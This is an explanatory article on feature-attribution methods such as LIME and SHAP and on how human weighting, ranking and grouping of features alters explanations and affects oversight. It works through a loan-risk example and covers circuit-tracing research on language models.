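# Human input into automated feature-attribution explanations and its effect on oversight

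## What attribution scores say and what a person can change

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a score for its contribution. A feature is a piece of information the model receives about a case, such as a missed payment, a word in an email or a patch of an image. The scores are useful mainly when the model is too complicated for anyone to read directly.

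Some attribution tools also accept input from people. A loan officer or a doctor can weight, rank, delete, or group features, or state beliefs about them in advance. This input turns the raw scores, as computed by the algorithm, into an adjusted explanation that may make more sense to readers. But exactly what the input changed matters a great deal to readers who are trying to find where the model has gone wrong.

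Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default. The average estimate across all applicants is 20%, but one applicant's is 50%. An attribution tool divides the 30-point difference among four features.

| Feature | Raw score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Postcode | +15 |
| Missed payments | +10 |
| Debt ratio (debts relative to income) | +8 |
| Income | −3 |
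| Total | +30 |

A positive score means the feature raised the estimate. Income has a negative score because this applicant earns enough to lower the risk a little. The numbers are invented, and the model is additive, meaning each feature adds or subtracts its own amount regardless of the other features' values. So if the bank reruns the application with the postcode set to its average value and everything else unchanged, the estimate falls by exactly 15 points, to 35%. Many real models are not additive, which makes a feature's contribution harder to define.

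### How LIME and SHAP compute the scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME only needs to run cases through a model and read the predictions, so it works without access to the model's internals. It represents the case as a row of switches, one per feature, all on, and makes many variants by turning random switches off. Turning a switch off removes a word from a text or greys out a patch of an image. In the loan example, it can replace a feature's value with the average.

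The tool runs every variant through the model and gives more weight to variants that stay close to the original case. Finally it fits a linear model to the results, choosing the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z')=\exp\!\left(-D^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $z'$ is a variant's row of switches and $z$ is the same variant in the form the model accepts. $f(z)$ is the model's prediction, $g(z')$ is the linear model's prediction, $D$ is the variant's distance from the original case, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores.

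In the loan example, switching off the postcode gives 35%, switching off missed payments gives 40%, and switching off both gives 25%. Only coefficients of 15, 10, 8 and −3 fit all the variants, so LIME recovers the four scores exactly because the model is additive. Where features interact, a linear fit leaves some error, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case may have no faithful linear explanation. Random sampling also adds error, because two runs draw different variants. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME's scores that users should not overlook.

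SHAP is based on a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess when nothing is known about a case. Features are then revealed one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because that change can depend on the order, a feature's SHAP value is its average credit over every possible order.

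Lundberg and Lee give a small example in which the order of adding symptoms matters. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the two symptoms' contributions must add up to 2. If the fever is added first, it contributes 5, and the cough then lowers the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. In the opposite order, the cough contributes 5 and the fever −3. Each symptom's average contribution is (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

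For $M$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a set of features that have already arrived, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction given only those. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Four loan features have 24 orderings. If the features are statistically independent of one another, the postcode adds 15 points in every one of them, so the averaging changes nothing. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, which is the feature's weight times the gap between its value and its average. If the postcode enters the model as the area's past default rate, with a weight of 1, then a rate of 25% against an average of 10% gives +15.

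SHAP scores always sum to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee combine this requirement with two others: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's usual weighting of variants does not guarantee that its scores will.

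Both methods depend on human decisions even before anyone supplies weights or rankings. Somebody chose LIME's distance function and the baseline against which a feature counts as high or low. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, a commentary on the notices that lenders send to refused applicants, accepts more than one way of picking the reasons for a refusal. A lender may compare each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. If those who only just passed come from areas that carry 5 points less risk than average, using them as the baseline changes the postcode score in the loan example to +20, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

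### What the model used and what ought to matter

Suppose a loan officer sees the postcode's score of +15 and objects that a postcode has nothing to do with whether this person will repay. She may well be right, but the score measures how much the model relied on the postcode, so it can be accurate even if the model should not have relied on it.

The CFPB commentary distinguishes quite strictly between the factors behind a decision and the factors a person can change. When a lender refuses credit based on a scoring system, the reasons in the notice must describe factors the system actually scored and include every factor that was a principal reason. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

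Researchers distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people expect or find convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. The worst outcome in this case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong. In the loan example, an explanation that listed missed payments and debt ratio but omitted the postcode would seem sensible to many loan officers. It would be less faithful than the raw scores, though, because changing the postcode would still move the estimate by 15 points.

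So nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by asking people whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful when people make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this tool because the highlights would alert them to the errors, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output.

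Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among those that confuse the two properties. Lundberg and Lee had compared SHAP's scores with the way people divided the credit, including 30 people who worked on the sickness score, and counted the close agreement in SHAP's favour. The criticism seems only partly fair to me, because Lundberg and Lee assumed that these people understood the model, which was simple enough to describe in a sentence. The same agreement would mean much less for a model that nobody can understand.

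*(Correction: the third sentence of the paragraph above is garbled. It should read: "The criticism seems only partly fair, because the test's premise was that the people understood the model, which was simple enough to describe in a sentence.")*

A better check is to compare the explanation with the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. For models that nobody can interpret directly, researchers use indirect tests, such as removing a supposedly important feature to see whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure how faithful an explanation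 is rather than look for a perfect one, since any simplification leaves something out.

Human expectations can also hide the reason for a system's decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an invented film review that mentions both Iran and the writer's disappointment at the film's length. The system rates the review negative because of the word "Iran", and would rate it positive if the word were "Hawaii". But the component that picks the highlights learned from human examples, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the rating looks like an innocent mistake to the reader.

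### Three places where human input can act

The loan officer's objection to the postcode can change the display, the calculation or the model.

The tool can change the display by hiding the postcode score, shrinking it or moving it down the list. The algorithm's raw scores stay the same, and the model still returns 50%.

Changes to the calculation happen before the tool produces scores. The officer might supply a prior belief about which features matter, or the tool might use weighted Shapley values, which don't treat all orderings of the features equally. Either change can alter the scores, but the estimate for the applicant is still 50%, and still 35% with an average postcode.

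Changing the model, for instance by retraining it without the postcode, can change the estimate itself. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this approach with a text classifier. Crowd workers marked words that seemed irrelevant, the researchers retrained the classifier without them, and it became more accurate on web pages from outside its training data.

If the model has changed, rerunning a batch of old applications will usually reveal it, because some of the predictions will differ. Rerunning them can't distinguish a change in how the attribution scores are displayed from a change in how they are calculated, because both alter the scores shown but not the predictions. Someone can tell the two apart only if the raw scores and the settings that produced them were kept.

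### The three jobs of an overseer

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems can detect anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, stay alert to over-reliance (following the model's output when it is wrong), and override or stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals. The duties for that list were postponed and begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

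For attribution tools, oversight means noticing wrong outputs, noticing wrong reasons, and getting them corrected. Doing one does not guarantee the others. If the missed payments belong to another person with the same name, the 50% estimate is wrong even though the model used missed payments sensibly. An estimate can also be accurate even though it relies on a postcode that the bank has no good reason to use.

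Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice that a classifier is relying on the wrong features. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The result may not carry over to a busy loan officer, because the students had all taken a machine-learning course and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Nobody had adjusted the explanations, either. If someone had first deleted the background, a sensible edit given that snow is not part of a wolf, the students would have lost the clue that exposed the classifier.

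Overseers need power as well as knowledge to correct a system's decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that they need ways to intervene in, overwrite or undo those decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists this "causal power" as one of four requirements. The others are enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations can help with the knowledge, but Gaube and colleagues caution that they don't guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

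Overseers also cannot make some corrections themselves. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers who overwrite a bad output themselves, and others who stop the system and call in developers to adapt it. A loan officer can fix a mistaken payment record or override one refusal, but she needs people who can retrain the model to stop it using postcodes. If she only deletes the postcode from the display, the next applicant from the same area still gets the same 15 points, and the officer who handles that file can no longer see them.

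## Collecting weights and rankings from people

If the bank wants its loan officer to do more than delete a postcode, it has to let her state which features matter. The tool's designers must choose what to ask, whom to ask, what form the answers take and whether people see the raw scores before answering. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe most of these choices for tools that use human input to decide which parts of an explanation to emphasise. They tested only a few combinations and offer the rest as possibilities.

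### What to ask

A tool can ask which features are relevant to the task, which are surprising, or which a person could change.

A feature's relevance depends on the task. An officer assessing risk might rank the postcode last, while an auditor looking for racial bias might rank it first, because postcodes can correlate with race. They could give opposite rankings even if they agreed completely about the model, so the form has to name the task. One of Lai and colleagues' sample questions does this by asking loan officers to rank features by their importance for assessing the example applicant's risk.

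Developers looking for errors are interested in surprising features. The sample question for this case is which features the model should *not* base its decisions on, and the officer would name the postcode. Lai and colleagues expect people to find this hard to answer unprompted, and suggest letting them pick out the surprising features from the model's explanation.

The features that matter most to the applicant are the ones she can change. She can pay off debts, for example, but she can't undo missed payments. Since people face different constraints, the question should explain what a change would involve and what it might cost. Her answers would not replace the reasons the bank must give in a refusal notice.

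None of these questions is about what the model did, so the officer's ranking is no evidence about the raw scores.

Lai and colleagues also recommend asking about a small sample of real cases, because people often explain their knowledge better with an example. They used ten film reviews, chosen so that the important words in them also appeared in many other reviews. Choosing such a sample is harder with loan data, because income may matter a great deal for an applicant who earns very little and hardly at all for one who earns a comfortable salary. The officer's views on ten applications may therefore not apply to others.

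### Whom to ask

Asking the person who will read the explanation is the simplest option, but it takes her time and effort. A panel of similar users can answer instead, assuming they share her preferences. That assumption looks weakest for features people can change, since little can be inferred about one applicant's options from another's. Domain experts can answer where users don't know enough, although an expert's explanation may not suit a beginner.

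Lai and colleagues tried both self-input and a panel. In their first experiment, each participant's answers shaped only that participant's explanations. In the second, they took a majority vote among people from the first experiment and used the result for everyone's explanations. They warn that a panel may be unrepresentative and that developers could deliberately misrepresent users' views.

The same click can also mean different things. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Talking Back* that an expert who rejects an explanation may mean that the output was right but the reason was wrong, while a novice who approves one may mean only that it was helpful. A tool that records only a thumbs up or down loses this distinction. The tool should also record whether a comment applies to one case or to all of them.

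### Tick-boxes, rankings, sliders and bars

Dix and colleagues propose forms that an answer might take, but they don't test which works best. One of the simplest forms is already in use.

Query-by-Browsing works out a database query from examples. The user marks some records as wanted and others as unwanted, and the system builds a decision tree that separates them. In a later release, which Dix (2025) describes in *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations*, users can also click a column heading to mark the column as important or tell the system to ignore it. The learning algorithm never uses an ignored column. It multiplies an important column's score by a fixed factor, which makes the column more likely to appear in the tree.

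Users can also mark a single cell as important or unimportant for one record. In Dix's example, the system has used the name "Tom" in its query, and the user greys out that cell. The algorithm is then less likely to choose the name column, but it still can. The mark has little influence near the top of the tree, where that record is one among many, and more influence further down. Dix notes that the algorithm cannot always follow the user's preferences.

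A person can be more specific by giving a rule, such as "salary greater than 10,000", or just a direction, such as "salary is large". Dix and colleagues also consider features missing from the data. For example, a doctor might cite an "irregular heart rhythm" inferred from a raw heart trace. People can express even more in free text, but a person or program then has to turn it into features.

Dix and colleagues imagine a doctor explaining a diagnosis with numerical importance scores. She gives a raised white blood cell count 0.8, fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. She could enter these numbers with sliders or by dragging the bars of a SHAP-style chart. In an image, she could shade the important regions more heavily. She could also rank the features and let the tool convert the ranks to a common scale.

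The doctor's numbers add up to 1.4, so a tool that requires weights to add up to 1 would rescale them to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If she later raised the figure for fever, the other two weights would fall even though she had not changed her mind about them.

Dix and colleagues hope that expressing human and machine reasoning as importances will make the two directly comparable. This only works if the numbers measure the same thing. A SHAP bar in the loan example shows percentage points added to one applicant's estimate, while the doctor's 0.8 has no unit. The tool also needs to prompt an officer who drags the postcode bar from +15 to zero to explain the change, because it might mean that postcodes should not count or that this particular postcode is unremarkable.

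Lai and colleagues generally recommend less precise input, such as ticks or rankings, because people's natural reasons are often qualitative. Research on decision-making gives this some support. Roszkowska (*Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, 2013) concludes that people are usually more confident about the order of criteria than about exact weights, and that groups can agree on an order more easily. Exact weights also depend heavily on the method used to obtain them.

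### Answering before or after seeing the scores

People give open-ended input without seeing the machine's scores, and critique-based input by agreeing or disagreeing with scores they are shown. Lai and colleagues collected more words per person through critique, but seeing the scores first may bias people's answers towards those scores.

People who critique an explanation are also limited to what the tool displays. If the tool shows only the ten highest-scoring features, they can't object to the eleventh or point out a feature the model should have used but didn't.

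Disagreement can also be ambiguous, because a person who rejects a feature may mean that it is irrelevant or that it points the wrong way. Participants in the film-review experiment tended to reject highlighted words that pointed against the review's overall sentiment, even when the colours marked their direction correctly. Lai and colleagues found these rejections an unreliable sign of irrelevance, so they instead treated as irrelevant a random sample of the words people had not selected. A loan officer could similarly reject income because its score is −3 in an application that looks risky overall. Separate buttons for "irrelevant" and "wrong direction" would help distinguish the two objections.

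Dix and colleagues propose asking for reasons when a person seems to contradict herself. Suppose the officer refuses an applicant after approving someone almost identical. The tool shows her both files, and she replies that the refused applicant has a much higher debt ratio. This can uncover a reason she wouldn't have thought to list, but it only reveals what separates the two cases. If both applicants have missed payments, she may not mention them.

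### A loan interface with draggable weights

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues built a loan interface for people with no technical background (*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, 2021). They designed it in online workshops with 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan who had applied for loans. The participants discussed invented applications, including a rejected one that closely resembled an approved one. They wanted to know every attribute the model used and how much each counted. One UK participant complained of being stereotyped: "you've got a certain postcode so you must be from a certain community".

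The interface showed decisions by a logistic regression model, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model used 26 attributes and was trained on 700 real loan decisions. For each application, the length of a bar showed an attribute's weight, and its colour showed the weight multiplied by the applicant's value, which is closer to an attribution score. People could drag the bars to change the weights, mark a decision as fair or unfair, and compare the application with similar ones.

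Nakao and colleagues then analysed how 388 people, most of them in Europe, used the interface. Participants had 20 minutes to explore 300 applications and consider whether the decisions were fair. The model was biased against foreign applicants, accepting them at 0.718 times the rate of citizens. A common US legal test treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory.

The 230 people who changed weights did so on about four applications each, on average. The model did not change while they worked. Afterwards, the researchers averaged the weights people had suggested for each application and used them to recalculate its result. Applications without suggestions kept their original weights.

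In the loan example, this would be like reducing the postcode's weight from 1 to 0.2 for one applicant. The postcode would then add 3 points instead of 15, and the estimate would fall to 38%. A neighbour with the same postcode would still get 15 points unless someone had changed the weight for them too.

With everyone's changes combined, the acceptance ratio improved from 0.718 to 0.814. The ratio only compares acceptance rates, so it can rise without the decisions becoming more accurate. But when the researchers applied each person's average weights separately, 115 people's weights improved the ratio and 115 people's weights made it worse.

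The two groups did not differ significantly in the weights they gave to nationality, but they did differ on other attributes, including credit risk and the type of loan. People may therefore have changed how the model treated foreigners without meaning to. The interface could not immediately show them the effect of their changes, which Nakao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

A later study, *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), also let people mark loan decisions as fair or unfair and adjust the weights. Its XGBoost model combined many decision trees, so it had no single coefficient for each attribute that people could replace by dragging a bar.

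### Turning a ranking into weights

Suppose the bank follows the advice to ask for less precise input, so the officer ranks missed payments first, then debt ratio, income and postcode. If the tool needs numerical weights, it has to calculate them from the ranking with a formula, commonly the rank-order centroid rule.

The rule takes the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. Roszkowska explains it with two features. The weights must add up to 1, so the more important feature has a weight between 0.5 and 1. If nothing else is known, the natural estimate is the midpoint, 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the other feature.

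With four features, there are four extreme cases that fit the officer's ranking. All the weight could go to missed payments, or the top two features could have a half each, the top three a third each, or all four a quarter each. Averaging these cases gives the centroid weights. For $N$ features, the weight of the feature in position $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=i}^{N}\frac{1}{j}$$

Missed payments therefore get (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.521, and the postcode gets (1/4)/4 = 0.0625.

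Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, compare this rule with several others. The rank-sum rule gives the four features 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides each by the total. The rank-reciprocal rule does the same with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

| Feature | Rank-order centroid | Rank sum | Rank reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.480 |
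| Debt ratio | 0.271 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| Income | 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Postcode | 0.0625 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

The postcode's weight nearly doubles between the first column and the last, although the officer's answer is the same. Her ranking fits any postcode weight from 0 to 0.25 and any weight for missed payments from 0.25 to 1. She supplied only the order, so the figure 0.0625 is less precise than it looks, and she never said that missed payments matter about eight times as much as the postcode. If the form had included a fifth feature and she had ranked it last, the weight for missed payments would have dropped to 0.457.

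Researchers disagree about which formula is best. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, found that the centroid rule identified the best option more accurately than the other rank-based formulas they tested. Danielson and Ekenberg show that such results depend on how the simulation generates people's supposed true weights. With six criteria and six options, the centroid rule found the best option 84.8% of the time under one assumption, more often than the other formulas. Under another assumption, it did so 80.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a variant of the rank-sum rule.

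*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* used weights that people had given. A mixture of the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal rules came closest on average, and the centroid rule did relatively poorly. This evidence seems more relevant to explanations, because readers may take the weights themselves seriously, and a formula can pick the right option even when its weights are wrong.

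The officer could also supply the spacing herself. *A multiple criteria nominal classification method in a web-based platform* (2019) describes a method in which people put cards in order, allowing ties, and insert blank cards where they see a larger gap. They then say how many times more important the top card is than the bottom one. Suppose the officer puts three blank cards between income and postcode and none elsewhere, and says that missed payments matter seven times as much as the postcode. With equal steps between cards, including the blanks, the four factors score 7, 6, 5 and 1, which gives weights of 0.37, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.05. Income now has far more weight than the centroid rule gave it, although her ranking is the same. However, she also has to estimate the ratio between top and bottom, which Danielson and Ekenberg consider difficult to do reliably.

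If the officer has no view on how far apart the weights should be, the tool can use her ranking only to limit which weights are allowed. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) describes drawing many random sets of weights that fit a person's ranking. The bank could run its calculation with each set and report the range of results. A conclusion that holds for nearly all the sets follows from the officer's ranking, while one that appears only with the centroid weights depends more on the formula.

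### Pooling several people's answers

Suppose a second officer has seen many defaults in one area and ranks the postcode first, followed by missed payments, debt ratio and income. Under the centroid rule, her weight for the postcode is 0.521 and her colleague's is 0.0625. The average is 0.29, which puts the postcode second overall, although neither officer ranked it second. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that the officers disagree.

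This also happens with real surveys. *Using pairwise comparisons to determine consumer preferences in hotel selection* (2024) found that the ranking produced by averaging people's ratings of six criteria matched few of their individual rankings. The study therefore also looked for the most common rankings, which seemed to describe the respondents more accurately.

Majority voting avoids averaging the numbers but has its own difficulties. *Gold Standard for Expert Ranking* (2016) combines rankings by taking each pair of items and using the order that most people prefer, and it notes that the results may not form a consistent ranking. Imagine three officers with these views:

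- missed payments, debt ratio, postcode
- debt ratio, postcode, missed payments
- postcode, missed payments, debt ratio

Two of the three officers rank missed payments above debt ratio, two rank debt ratio above postcode, and two rank postcode above missed payments. These majority preferences form a cycle, so any single ranking the tool displays must contradict two of the officers on at least one pair of features.

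It is safer to keep every individual ranking and show the spread next to any pooled figure. For the first two officers, the tool could show that one ranked the postcode first and the other last. It should also check that both officers were answering the same question, since one may have been thinking about risk and the other about fairness.

When opinions fall into clear groups, the tool can pool each group separately. Dix and colleagues suggest something similar for training a model, arguing that experts can reach the same conclusion by different but equally valid reasoning. They also suggest giving more weight to people with more expertise. That could be sensible if the second officer knows the area, but someone has to decide whose experience counts, and readers should be able to see how much each person's ranking contributed.

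## Choosing and grouping the features that receive scores

Someone at the bank had decided that there would be four features before the two officers ranked them. Like the choice of baseline, that decision shapes the explanation.

Suppose the bank combines missed payments and debt ratio into one feature called "repayment record". Its score is +18, and the postcode drops to second place. If the bank instead splits missed payments into three monthly features, they score +4, +3 and +3, and all three rank below debt ratio.

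| Position | Original features | Two features combined | Missed payments split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Postcode +15 | Repayment record +18 | Postcode +15 |
| 2 | Missed payments +10 | Postcode +15 | Debt ratio +8 |
| 3 | Debt ratio +8 | Income −3 | Missed payment, month 1 +4 |
| 4 | Income −3 | | Missed payment, month 2 +3 |
| 5 | | | Missed payment, month 3 +3 |
| 6 | | | Income −3 |

Every column adds up to 30, and every number is correct. But if the tool shows only the top feature, combining the other two hides the postcode. If it shows the top two, splitting missed payments into separate features hides them, although together they still add 10 points.

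Using real data, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that sorting a feature's values into ranges or merging its categories can change its SHAP rank while the model stays the same. As a result, someone reading the explanation can overlook a protected feature such as age or race.

### Adding scores together or scoring the group

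A tool can score a group by adding up its members' scores or by treating the group as a single feature when it calculates the scores. Both methods give the repayment record +18 because the loan model is additive.

They can disagree when features interact. A different model might add 30 points only if an applicant has missed payments, a high debt ratio and a high-risk postcode. If SHAP uses harmless values for the features it hasn't revealed yet, only the last feature revealed completes the combination, so it gets all 30 points. Each feature comes last in a third of the orderings, so each scores +10.

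Adding the finished scores of the two features in the repayment record gives the record +20 and leaves the postcode at +10. If the tool instead treats the record as one feature, it has only two features to order, and each scores +15. Grouping the two repayment features this way raises the postcode's score by half, so readers need to know which method the tool used.

### Choosing pieces of text with CafGa

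Text has no obvious equivalent of the bank's four columns, since a tool could score words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose the units to score.

In CafGa, the user enters a prompt and a test for the answer, such as whether it contains the word "no". She can divide the text by word, sentence or paragraph, then make any phrase a separate segment. Segments can't overlap. CafGa removes different combinations of segments, asks the language model for ten answers to each altered prompt, and records the share that pass the test. It then estimates each segment's Shapley value with a weighted linear regression, treating each segment as a single feature.

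Boyle and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer doesn't want raw meat. The model correctly advises against it. Scoring whole sentences highlights the two that contain these facts, but a developer wants to know whether the model took into account that tartare is the *only* dish. She separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest of their sentences, and these phrases receive high scores.

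CafGa compares the two segmentations with deletion and insertion curves, which track how the prediction changes as the tool removes or restores the highest-scoring segments. The fidelity score rises from 0.77 to 0.96. The curves count the percentage of words changed rather than the number of segments, so large segments don't gain an unfair advantage.

The higher score suggests that the developer's phrases locate the influential text more precisely, but it doesn't prove that the model combined the facts as she would. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge some circularity, because CafGa removes text both to calculate the scores and to check them. They also warn that having few groups can obscure important information within each group, while having many makes the calculation much slower.

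In the first of two stages of testing, ten people used the tool to make explanations for five kinds of task, including judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions that required several facts, and examining prompts that contained errors. Six participants had machine-learning experience, but none had worked with attribution explanations before. On a seven-point scale, the experienced users gave ease of use an average rating of 5.0, and the novices gave it 3.0. Both groups thought the tool helped them understand the language model, with ratings of 5.8 and 6.3.

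In the second stage, four experts compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the one that best informed them of the model's decision logic and correctness. They preferred the human-made explanations in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. MExGen starts with large pieces of text and subdivides only the highest-scoring one, so it can fail to pinpoint important phrases elsewhere.

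The judges clearly preferred segments that followed the meaning of the text, but there were only four of them, and a preferred explanation isn't necessarily faithful. The study also didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone catch a mistake. Examining the faulty prompts was the task closest to an overseer's work, and there the human-made explanations only tied with PartitionSHAP, at 50% each.

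### Grouping parts of a language model by hand

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, face a similar choice when they study the inner workings of a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a map of the steps between a prompt and the model's next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024.

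Both papers use "feature" for a component inside the model that becomes active on particular text, such as mentions of Texas. To find these internal features, the researchers train a more readable network to imitate part of the original model. The graph connects the words of the prompt, the active internal features and the possible next words. It also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the imitation failed to reproduce. The strength of a connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

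$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its link to the target. An internal feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections, much as the loan estimate is the sum of its contributions.

An algorithm prunes the graph by keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. The result can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so people do the rest by hand:

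- They label internal features by reading texts that activate them and checking which next words they promote. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.
- They group related nodes into "supernodes", each drawn as a single box.
- They choose which parts of the graph to show in a simplified diagram.

In one prompt, the model has to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three internal features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped all three because only the D from "digital" matters for the acronym. The same grouping might be wrong for another prompt.

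Lindsey and colleagues use the method to study how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram has a path from a "Dallas" group to a "Texas" group and then to a group that promotes the answer "Austin". To test the path, they suppressed the Dallas group in the original model. Activity in the Texas group fell, while the group for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the Texas group with the corresponding one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

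They fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't choose groups to fit the results. But because they changed whole groups at once, the tests can't show that every feature belongs in its group. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse.

Both research teams acknowledge how much judgment is involved. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications" and say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues write that manual grouping "likely loses information". They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

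Labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a feature that detects the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that detects a sum ending in 5. They had relied on examples of text in which the feature was active. They could check it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but such a complete check isn't possible for most subjects.

### Attempts to automate the grouping

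Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method covered the range of groups they needed. Later researchers have made more progress, partly because labelling and grouping one graph by hand can take an hour or two.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by explicit rules. They record which words activate each internal feature across a few related prompts, then use fixed thresholds to assign it a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a group. A researcher can trace each assignment to the threshold that produced it and edit the result. However, Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot examples and did not formally test how much the groups depend on the threshold values.

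For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the rules put 458 internal features into eight groups. A human-made version put 21 features into five groups. Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the model's answers to questions about the other 49 US states to Austin, by suppressing the original state's groups and amplifying the Dallas ones. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and for 38 with the human-made ones. Two very different groupings can therefore pass the same test about equally well, so passing it doesn't establish that either is the right way to divide the model.

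In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cluster internal components by how similar they are in which prompt words activate them and in which next words they promote or suppress. They set negative similarities to zero and then take the harmonic mean of the two, so two components that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a combined similarity of zero. In tests on questions about capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposing effects, compared with at least 10% for simpler clustering methods.

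People still choose how many groups ADAG makes, and Arora and colleagues used 64 for these questions. They also compared a human expert's descriptions of eight hand-picked groups with a language model's. The two described what activated the groups about equally well, and the language model described the groups' effects better. But the language model had 20 attempts at each description, and another language model scored the descriptions.

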